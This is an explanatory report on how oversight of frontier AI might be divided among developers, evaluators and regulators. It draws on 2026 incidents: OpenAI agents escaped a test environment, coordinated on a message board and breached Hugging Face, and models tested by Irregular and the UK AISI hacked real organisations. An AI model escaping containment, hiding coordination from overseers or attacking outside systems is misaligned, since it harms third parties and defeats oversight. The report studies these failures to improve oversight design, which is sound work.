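# Joint oversight bodies or divided accountability: who should answer for what in overseeing frontier AI

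## What are the two designs, and who does what?

Overseeing frontier AI means checking the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the companies that build them, for serious danger, and acting on the findings. Three kinds of party take part. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains such systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices; some laws and agreements call it an auditor. A *regulator* is a public authority with legal power to set rules, demand information, impose penalties or order a stop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, so which companies count as frontier developers can change from year to year.

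Most proposals give all three parties a role but differ over how to connect them. Under *divided accountability*, each oversight function belongs to one named party, which answers for it. The other design has a *joint oversight body*, a standing body in which at least two of the three kinds of party set standards, share findings or make decisions together. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) favours division and cites American drug approval as a precedent. The drug company's fees fund the review of its trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the product is safe.

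### What each party can do that the others cannot

The developer has the model and nearly all the information about it: the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the training records, the internal test results and the staff who know why they built it as they did. Only the developer can repair a fault, but its judgement is the weak point. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pursue speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, and whose safety teams are pressed to narrow a test or sign off early. Developers also decide who else gets access to a model and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

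An evaluator has testing skill but only partial independence, because most evaluators need the developer to give them access again. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them, which no developer can do from the inside. The field is also small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. An evaluator cannot compel anyone to act, so if the developer ignores its report, it can at most publish it, and only if the contract allows.

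Only the regulator has legal force. It can bind developers that would rather not take part. Without that power, careful companies pay for checks while careless ones save the money. Regulators tend to lack staff and computing power. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Some public bodies have the skill but no legal force. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed, but CAISI works through voluntary agreements. When such an institute tests a model, it is doing the evaluator's job, even though it is a public body.

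*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes that whoever is best placed to carry out an evaluation should have primary responsibility for it. Developers would then test what a model can do, and outsiders such as governments and civic groups would often study its effects on society. This rule is sensible for assigning tests but much less useful for deciding who should judge the results, because the party that knows most about a model usually also gains most from releasing it.

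### What counts as an outside check

Auditors in other fields classify audits by who does them, and ANSI, the American standards institute, distinguishes three types. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. A second-party audit is done by someone with a stake in the result, typically a customer inspecting a supplier, and a third-party audit by an outsider without one. These categories are awkward to apply to AI. In its report on AI accountability, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, quotes a comment from three advocacy groups that uses "second-party" for vendors under contract to the company. By that definition, a firm that a developer picks and pays is a second party, even if its staff feel independent, but most writers on AI call it a third-party evaluator.

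The difference affects how much outside checking one thinks already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. That description fits much of the market, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes also do evaluations. The nonprofit METR also reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from using their products without paying for all the computing power.

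Outsiders can evaluate a model, which measures what it does under test, or audit the company that built it. As Brundage and colleagues use the term, an audit covers the whole organisation, including how it guards the weights against theft, how it uses its models internally before any release, and who signs off on risk. NTIA lists questions of this kind, such as whether an internal reviewer who has real power and did not help build the system has examined it. Prompting the model can't answer that question. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole.

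Kalkar and colleagues instead want each finding tied to a defined service, in a particular version and setting, and they warn against extending it to a developer or product brand in general. Both positions seem right about different risks, since a company with poor security can have a model that passes every test, and a well-run company can still release a bad model. An overseer who wants to cover both risks needs both kinds of check, and must be clear about which one a certificate is based on.

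### The seven functions

Oversight has seven functions: setting the standard, choosing and paying the evaluator, granting access, testing, judging whether the risk is acceptable, ordering a stop or penalty, and investigating incidents. People most often confuse testing with judging. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) divides an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, doubts that the same organisation should both generate facts and analyse them, because the skills differ. METR's tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts, while its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk analysed evidence the company had already assembled. Kalkar and colleagues make the separation a principle, describing findings as "evidence, not verdicts".

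The table gives the owner of each function in a pure version of each design.

| Function | Divided design | Joint design |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A public standards authority | The joint body, by vote |
| Choosing and paying the evaluator | A public fund administrator, with compulsory fees from developers | The joint body, from its members' contributions |
| Granting access | The developer, under a legal duty | The joint body sets the terms, and its developer members comply |
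| Testing | The evaluator | A mixed team that reports to the joint body |
| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | The licensing regulator | The joint body, by vote |
| Ordering a stop or penalty | The licensing regulator | The joint body, by vote |
| Investigating incidents | A separate public investigator | The joint body, even where its own decision is at issue |

The divided design needs several public offices, because an authority that wrote the standard, applied it and then investigated the resulting accident would be judging its own work. Kalkar and colleagues extend this separation further. In their scheme, rule-makers do not apply the rules, those who apply the rules do not police themselves, and those who pay for evaluations do not control them. The scheme requires fifteen kinds of participant, from insurers to an arbitration authority, and they concede that many of the supporting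 bodies do not yet exist or have no mandate to do this work.

Who judges acceptable risk in the divided column is open to argument. A legislature could leave that judgement with the developer and give the regulator only the power to stop a release. The design would still be divided, since each function would have a single owner, but the developer would be free to launch until the regulator intervened.

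### Division and fragmentation

When many organisations oversee one industry, their responsibilities may have been carefully divided or never planned. Responsibilities are clearly divided when every function has one owner, and fragmented when some functions have no owner or several.

Hatheway describes a plan that the White House was weighing in May 2026. Under one option, three security offices (the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence) would have overseen the review of new models, but the review would not necessarily have led to a block on release. This option had two faults, because it divided responsibility for judging models among three offices and might have left no one responsible for stopping a release. California's new laws on AI auditors leave a less obvious gap. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework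 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate who may conduct an audit but do not require any developer to obtain one.

Self-assessment differs from fragmentation because a rule that tells the developer to test its own model names an owner for the testing. Many think the developer is the wrong owner, but that problem is a conflict of interest, which adding more organisations will not fix. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which ninety record self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice. The provisions that offer a choice are closer to fragmentation, since nobody knows who owns the testing until someone has chosen.

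Evidence of fragmentation therefore does not by itself support a joint body, since a legislature can fill a gap by naming who is responsible. A joint body can also leave responsibility fragmented. If it can block a release, and two federal agencies can also block it under older powers, three bodies are again responsible for the stop order.

### How strong a joint body can be

Joint bodies vary in strength, and the weakest share information. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, does this when it describes how its member firms use outside assessments to confirm or supplement their own. Stronger bodies agree common standards. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is an example of this work from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on internationally recognised ways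 to measure advanced AI. Both groups illustrate these activities, but neither is strictly a joint oversight body, because the Forum represents developers and the Network brings together governments, so neither mixes the two.

Joint testing is stronger, because the parties produce the evidence together and find it harder to dispute afterwards. In the strongest form, a joint body decides whether a model can be released. The FINRA-style body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 would have that power if his plan were fully carried out. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, experts, industry and government would share its board, and a frontier model would eventually have to pass its tests to enter the US market.

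The grades of joint oversight matter because the two designs conflict only at the higher ones. If a developer, an evaluator and a regulator meet every month to compare findings, each still makes its own decisions and answers for them. This remains mostly true if they adopt common standards. But once they vote on a release, the decision no longer belongs to any one of them.

### A dangerous finding one week before release

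Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Friday. A week earlier, an evaluator finds that the model can break into a hospital's network from start to finish without human help, and that the safeguards do not reliably prevent it. The timing is realistic. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a voluntary standard among evaluators describes twenty as often necessary.

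Where no law applies, the evaluator tells the developer what it found, and its contract determines whether it may tell anyone else. The developer then decides what to do. If that decision proves wrong, a court may work out years later who owed what to whom.

In the divided design, the evaluator sends its full findings to the developer and the licensing regulator on the same day. The developer may contest them, and Kalkar and colleagues would let a panel of other qualified evaluators give a further opinion, though a week leaves little time for that. The regulator then decides. Each party answers for mistakes in its own function. The evaluator answers if it ran the test badly, and the developer answers if it withheld a more capable version of the model. If the findings were sound and the regulator cleared the release anyway, the regulator must explain why, and it must equally defend blocking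 a model that turns out to be harmless. The danger is that harm can arise between these functions even when everyone does their own job properly. For example, the evaluator may have tested the model correctly but without a software tool that the developer adds on launch day, and the hospital then loses its records.

California's expert recommendations of November 2026 lean towards this design but change who makes one of the decisions. Evaluators would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the state could halt a model at once, subject to court review. But the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), so the developer would still make the first decision.

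In the joint design, the evaluator reports the same finding to a body with nine seats, three for each kind of party. All the members learn of it together, including the developer's competitors unless the rules keep them out. The advantages are that the engineers who built the safeguards can go through the test logs that afternoon with the people who broke them, and an official can hear both sides before forming a view. The body then votes without the developer concerned. That leaves eight members, who could tie, so it matters a great deal whether the rules treat a tie as permission or refusal.

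If the joint body allows the release and the hospital is harmed as a result, the body answers as a whole. A statute could make it liable, and the victims would then at least know whom to sue. But it is hard to divide responsibility among the members, because the officials relied on the evaluators, the evaluators relied on the developers' assurances about the safeguards, and all of them voted. Unless someone outside the body has the power to investigate, the body also has to investigate its own decision.

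### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

For several years governments could leave these questions open, because voluntary testing seemed to be enough. In 2026 AI agents under test attacked outside systems, and public authorities had to improvise. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models in June, and that OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. Hassabis published his plan for a mixed board the following month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. By September the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) listed proposals for independent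 audits, verification organisations, a single semi-independent tester, government approval before release, and assessors embedded inside the companies. Before anyone had chosen among these proposals, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that same month to embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic signed up the consulting firm Accenture. Two months later the California experts suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself.

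## Who was responsible in the AI incidents of 2026?

In four cases in 2026, AI agents acted against people and organisations that had no part in the agents' work. The cases are useful evidence about responsibility because each left a dated record of when somebody first noticed, whom they told, and who could have stopped it. A developer was running the agents in two cases, a private evaluator in another, and a public evaluator in the last.

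### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI configured the environment, ran the test, and switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity, so a rule requiring checks before release would not have covered it.

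OpenAI staff noticed the first signs more than six weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. The UN's scientific panel on AI covered the same events in a brief of 21 September. According to the summary of that brief in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

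Between those dates OpenAI had two more chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal software server, and the next day responders found signs of an administrator-level breach. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or see why the messages mattered, although one team had seen such activity in May and the responders had identified it in June. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

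The on-call staff had some excuse at the time, because a test of hacking ability produces suspicious traffic, and someone who looks at one alert at a time may see only a normal evaluation. That excuse is weaker for the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and published a notice on 16 July. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own agents. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told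 the public on 21 July.

Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents at the source. It now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Among other steps, it plans to specify which teams must join the response to such an incident and to clarify who may decide to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and restore service. The need to clarify this suggests that its staff did not already know who could make these decisions.

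The outside investigation did not settle this question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' conduct for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, within dates that OpenAI set. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The fullest account of why the June run continued therefore comes from OpenAI, whose staff let it continue.

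### One contractor and four developers

Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests the hacking ability of AI models for their developers. During its tests, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular had intended to run these tests without internet access, but the models had it. The earliest cases that Anthropic found date from April, and Google's date from May.

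The companies describe the fault differently. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had written a prompt telling its models that they had no internet access, and neither party knew that this was false. Anthropic says it could have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand, watch the logs live, and read the transcripts more thoroughly. It writes that both sides could have done more, and that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

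Anthropic's version is more convincing, partly because it goes against the company's interest. Irregular ran the environment and had the most direct control over its settings. But a developer that puts an unreleased model without its usual safeguards into someone else's network has good reason to check that the network is closed.

The first notice came from Hugging Face, a victim outside the group. OpenAI's disclosure followed on 21 July and prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular then told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three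 Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

So a client found the fault before the evaluator did. This casts some doubt on the idea that an evaluator with several clients will spot what no single developer can. Irregular was the only party that could see all four developers' tests, and some of the errors look alike. In Anthropic's worst case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI describing the same coincidence, and Google had a case of it too. All three may well have been running the same exercise.

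All three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July belong to this group. Anthropic later reported a fourth, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also place in a third-party environment, without naming the contractor. The Hugging Face breach does not belong here, since OpenAI describes an internal evaluation on its own infrastructure. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) connects Irregular with the breach, but The Record treats the Irregular incidents as separate.

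The companies differed more in how they disclosed the incidents than in the fault itself. Anthropic published within a week of finding its cases. Meta confirmed its own in early August, after the news site The Information had broken the story (Fortune, 2026). Google learned of its three breaches at the end of July but did not confirm them until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google said it had seen no need for public disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped each time. The Irish Times reports that Google made sure the three breached companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*).

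Google's silence probably did not prolong the danger, since the victims and the contractor knew, but it kept others from learning how common the problem was. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, described the contractor's refusal on 7 August to say whether other labs were affected, when Google was already one of the unnamed companies. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed its account to let some of the parties complete their disclosures. That was a reasonable courtesy, but it let each client control what the public learned. A critic quoted by The Record complained that outside readers could not check anything in Irregular's post, and the company assured readers that no active issues remained while it was still conducting its audit.

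### The Australian Medicare portal

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The sites reportedly included a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly knew of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

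If those dates are right, between ten days and nearly six weeks passed before the government heard. Only OpenAI could have prevented the access in June, because it was operating the agents. By August it was too late for prevention, and the Australian authorities were the ones who could check which records were exposed, close the weakness and warn anyone affected, but only once OpenAI had told them.

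Some delay is defensible, since a company has to confirm what happened and find the right official. But Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact the victims after identifying its incidents, while OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. This may be because Hugging Face had already published a notice and was looking for the culprit. A victim that hasn't noticed an incident depends on the developer to disclose it.

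### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

From 25 to 28 July, agents in a cyber evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the internet. These actions failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two of its challenges, according to the passage of its incident report that Willison quotes.

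AISI ran these tests and, unlike Irregular, deliberately left internet access on. OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, explains that AISI wanted agents to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had also disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. AISI could have stopped the tests at any time, but the activity continued over four days, so any live monitoring it had did not end the problem quickly.

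OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face breach four days before AISI's problem began, and that disclosure alone was a good reason to recheck any test with an open connection. Anthropic had also halted its own cyber evaluations two days before the problem began, after finding that its models, including one called Mythos 5, may have reached the internet. The Record reports that Mythos 5 was also involved in AISI's incident. It is unclear whether AISI knew of the halt, because Anthropic mentions notifying Irregular and the three victims on 27 July but does not mention AISI.

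This case also weakens conflict of interest as an explanation, though it fits the other three cases rather well. Developers and their contractors have money at stake and reasons to hurry. AISI has no models to sell or clients to keep, yet it also made a serious mistake. Removing the conflict of interest does not make an evaluator's tests safe, though it may make the evaluator more candid, and AISI did publish its own count of what went wrong by 5 August.

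### Which kind of failure was it?

Oversight can fail because no one is responsible for a function, because whoever is responsible does it badly, or because information does not reach the party able to act. The table sorts the main failures by these three causes.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but its incident leaders did not learn what they meant | Information did not reach the party able to act |
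| OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June | Unowned function: the right to stop it was unclear |
| OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, after the breach of its own server | An owner who failed |
| Neither Irregular nor its clients made sure that the test network was closed | Unowned function |
| OpenAI reportedly learned of the Medicare access in August and told the government in September | Information did not reach the party able to act |
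| AISI ran agents on the open internet without effective limits | An owner who failed |

Two of these judgements are debatable. The on-call staff did investigate the June alert and give advice, so one could argue that they were responsible and failed. But OpenAI's later promise to clarify who may pause a run suggests that the problem was larger than one poor decision. One could also argue that Irregular, as the network's operator, was responsible for its settings and so failed at its own job. But either side could have checked the connection, and the misunderstanding Anthropic describes is what one would expect when nobody has settled whose task that is.

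The failures also show that the usual list of oversight functions leaves out containing the tests. Someone was responsible for testing in every evaluation described here, but often no one was clearly responsible for containment. None of the failures resulted from a decision to release a model either, so a regulator with full power to block releases might have had no reason to use it in the summer of 2026.

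### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has ruled on his allegations. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing practices are a public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

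California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the numbers are right, an authority with legal powers learned of about fifty incidents that voluntary disclosure had not revealed.

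The state also alleges that OpenAI still had trouble stopping runs. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If a court accepts this account, the problem in September was mainly OpenAI's slow response after it detected the escape.

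Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major developer has identified. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Its complaint has some merit, since Google, Meta and Anthropic had incidents too. But OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had built, after its staff had seen warnings, so its position differs from that of a client whose contractor left a connection open.

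California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to users separately. If the penalties were only $400,000, the order and the loss of profits would matter much more to OpenAI.

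California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already helped to clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 through a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. A suit against OpenAI may not establish whether that agreement gave the state a warning it could have used. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation.

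### Would a joint body have helped?

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure to connect them. A joint oversight body would provide that structure. A sceptic would reply that a legal duty to report incidents by a deadline would have done as much, with far less bureaucracy.

OpenAI's incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, so the company's delegate to a joint body could hardly have explained it. A reporting duty has the advantage of applying to the whole company, including the staff who had seen something. If the law had given developers 72 hours to report any agent that got around the limits of its environment, a report on the May sighting would have been due around 29 May, and one on the June alert by 30 June, eleven days before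 the agents first compromised Hugging Face.

That result depends on how the duty is worded. If it applied only once an outsider had suffered harm, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until it made the connection on 20 July. Staff who saw no reason to stop a run might also see no reason to report it, and a report is of little use unless someone competent reads it. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a plan that would extend the state's disclosure rules to loss-of-control events, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. Whether the extension covers near misses will matter more than whether it covers attacks, because attacks tend to come to light anyway.

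In the Irregular cases, a joint body could have spread Anthropic's discovery in hours instead of days. But it could not have shared anything between April and late July, because nobody had noticed the open connection. Common rules for test networks would have been more useful, and Irregular now wants the field to discuss standards for internet access. Developers and evaluators would have to contribute to such rules because they know how the tests work, but a public authority could still issue them. For Google's breaches, the deadline clearly works better than a joint body, which might have kept the facts confidential among its members. The deadline would have brought them to a regulator in early August.

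A deadline is also the better remedy for the Medicare case, provided that the developer has to notify the victim as well as its home regulator, because an American joint body would probably have had no seat for the Australian government. AISI's tests offer more support for the joint design. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, and a same-day channel to other evaluators could have warned AISI before its trouble began on the 25th. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on the 27th, when the agents were already active. But AISI had gone ahead despite OpenAI's public warning, so a second warning might not have changed its decision.

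Unlike a deadline, a joint body could also supply expertise. OpenAI says recognising this kind of behaviour can take specialists in alignment, safety and security. An outside expert on call on 27 June might have understood the alert. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Either design could provide that help without having developers, evaluators and officials vote together.

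If the joint body also had to investigate incidents, its members would have had conflicts of interest in 2026. The organisations most likely to hold seats, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, a leading private evaluator and Britain's public evaluator, all had incidents that year. If every member with an incident of its own had stepped aside, few people with the necessary expertise would have remained to judge the others.

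## What does theory predict when oversight is divided or shared?

The incidents of a single year cannot show which design works better in general, but economists and political scientists have spent decades modelling how one party can check another. Most of their models contain a *principal*, who wants something done, and an *agent*, who does it and knows more about it than the principal. In AI oversight, the public is the principal and the developer is the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of such relationships, in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. An overseer is also an agent in this chain, so someone has to check its work too.

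Models of collusion and shirking mostly favour divided accountability. The best arguments for shared oversight come from models of information and error, but the case for sharing information is much stronger than the case for sharing decisions.

### Collusion between the checker and the checked

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) puts a supervisor between the principal and the agent. In its example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. A production engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty.

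If the owner can see every payment among the three, the problem is easy. He pays the engineer the same wage whatever the report says, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and pays the worker less after a bad report, so the worker takes care. But if the worker and the engineer can make a secret side deal, they can split the extra money the worker gets for a good report. The engineer then always under-reports, so the owner learns nothing however much he pays, and there is no point in hiring an engineer. Tirole calls this case extreme. If the owner later observes something that depends on the true quality of the pieces, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to be strict.

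Tirole expects most side deals to involve something other than cash, citing the sociologist Michel Crozier's finding that foremen in French state organisations usually sided with their workers. The obvious way for an AI company to reward an evaluator is with another contract. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that evaluators who depend on continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Nobody has to propose a deal, because both sides know that the company will choose the next evaluator.

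A hypothetical example shows how large a penalty may be needed to make honesty worthwhile. An evaluator has found a flaw, and reporting it would lose the evaluator repeat business worth 30. If the evaluator conceals the flaw, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds out and imposes a penalty. Concealment therefore costs a tenth of the penalty on average, so reporting the flaw pays only if the penalty exceeds 300. More generally, the penalty must exceed the lost business divided by the chance of detection.

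A small evaluator may not have 300 to lose. If the whole firm is worth 100, no fine can deter it unless the chance of detection rises above 30 percent. A legislature could raise that chance, for example by having a second evaluator repeat some tests, and at 50 percent a penalty just over 60 would be enough. It could instead have a public office assign evaluators. An evaluator would then not lose business by giving a bad report, so even a small penalty would be enough. Field experiments have examined how strongly real auditors respond to such changes.

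An evaluator can also help a client by testing less thoroughly. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish deals to misreport what the supervisor found from advance deals in which the supervisor is paid to stop monitoring. They show that the principal can ignore the advance deals if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. AI testing seldom meets that condition, because a careful test of a dangerous capability takes specialists and weeks of work. An evaluator that agrees to a narrow test may do as much damage as one that hides a finding, and it is harder to catch because there is no hidden finding to discover.

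Tirole also argues that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, which he gives as a reason why organisations use outside consultants and governments employ mobile corps of civil servants. This is a problem for embedded assessment, because outsiders become useful by staying long enough to understand a company's systems. Rotating them would weaken their ties with the staff but lose much of what they had learned. The problem is worse for a joint oversight body, where the same delegates may meet every month for years. A developer whose own model is due before the board next spring has good reason to be lenient about a rival's model now.

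### One regulator or several

Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government that cannot fully trust its regulators may do better with more of them. They assume that regulators are "nonbenevolent" and will make a deal with the firm if it suits them. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several such regulators leaves each with less discretion. Competition between them also makes it easier to design rules under which nobody gains from a side deal, and social welfare rises.

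The intuition carries over to AI fairly well. A developer that wants to hide a dangerous result from a single all-purpose regulator has only one office to win over. If a licensing regulator reads the safety tests and a separate public investigator examines incidents, the licensing office's silence helps the developer much less, because the investigator may still expose the danger. A joint oversight body loses this protection if it merges the two sources of evidence, and divided offices lose it if they both rely on the same documents from the developer.

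Dividing oversight has drawbacks in these models. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two that deal with the same firm in sequence. With two, the firm earns less from its private information, but economic efficiency also falls. In AI, this would mean that some useful and reasonably safe releases happen late or never. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) finds that two regulators who do not fully coordinate monitor the firm more but demand weaker results. An AI developer in that position might file many reports while facing looser safety targets.

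In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's model, regulators who fully coordinate achieve the best outcome possible given the firm's private information. This is probably the most favourable result for joint regulation in this literature. Whether to follow it or Laffont and Martimort depends on whether one worries more about honest regulators getting in each other's way or about industry capturing a regulator. Capture seems the greater danger in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of very rich developers and regulators often lack expertise of their own. Even so, regulators in a divided design should coordinate their demands on the developer, which they can do without merging their evidence or powers.

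### Shared blame

Collusion needs two parties who gain from it. Shirking needs only a group whose members share the credit or blame for a common result, and Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gives the standard account of it. An outsider sees what the team produces but not who contributed what. Call the value of the result *x*, and let each member *i* receive a share *s*ᵢ(*x*). Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the model, writes out the condition that the shares use up the whole value:

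*s*₁(*x*) + *s*₂(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ(*x*) = *x*

Economists call this budget balance. Effort is at the efficient level when each member works until the burden of a little more effort equals what it adds to *x*. A selfish member will go that far only if he keeps everything he adds, so his share must rise by 1 whenever *x* rises by 1. If that holds for all *n* members, the shares together rise by *n*, but under budget balance they can rise by only 1. So with two or more members, no way of dividing the result gives everyone the right incentive. On a board of nine with equal shares, a member who works harder keeps only a ninth of the added benefit.

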